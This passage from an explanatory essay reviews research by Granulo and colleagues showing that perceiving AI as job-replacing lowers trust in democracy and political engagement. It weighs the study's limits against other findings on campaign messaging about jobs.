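Governments may also have a practical reason to answer public concern, because some beliefs about AI seem to weaken people's faith in democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think AI would replace jobs rather than create them. Those who expected it to replace jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, after the researchers controlled for political, demographic and technology-related factors.

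People who are already disillusioned with politics may expect the worst from AI, so the survey alone can't show which came first. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who saw AI presented as replacing labour reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy than those who saw it presented as creating labour, and they were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI.

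The experiments are good evidence that the two messages had different effects. But since they compared bad news with good news, the bad news may have lowered trust, or the good news may have raised it. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* notes that the researchers didn't study why the messages had these effects. Participants may have blamed the government for failing to protect workers, or felt that nothing they did would make a difference.

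If fear of losing work makes people withdraw from politics, election results will understate how worried they are. Politicians who wait for AI to become a top issue could be waiting for voters who have already withdrawn. The result also complicates the advice that campaigners should talk about jobs. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, people said messages about jobs were the most likely to make them take action, but Granulo's participants became less willing to engage after reading that AI would replace labour.

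The two results may be compatible if it matters whether people think they can change the outcome. A request to sign a petition implies that they can, while a prediction of job losses may make the losses sound inevitable. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* quotes Granulo suggesting that governments could tell people that democratic choices can shape the future of work. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same forecast of job losses and telling a random half about an upcoming vote on AI. If Granulo is right, that half should be more willing to take part, provided they believe the vote will count.
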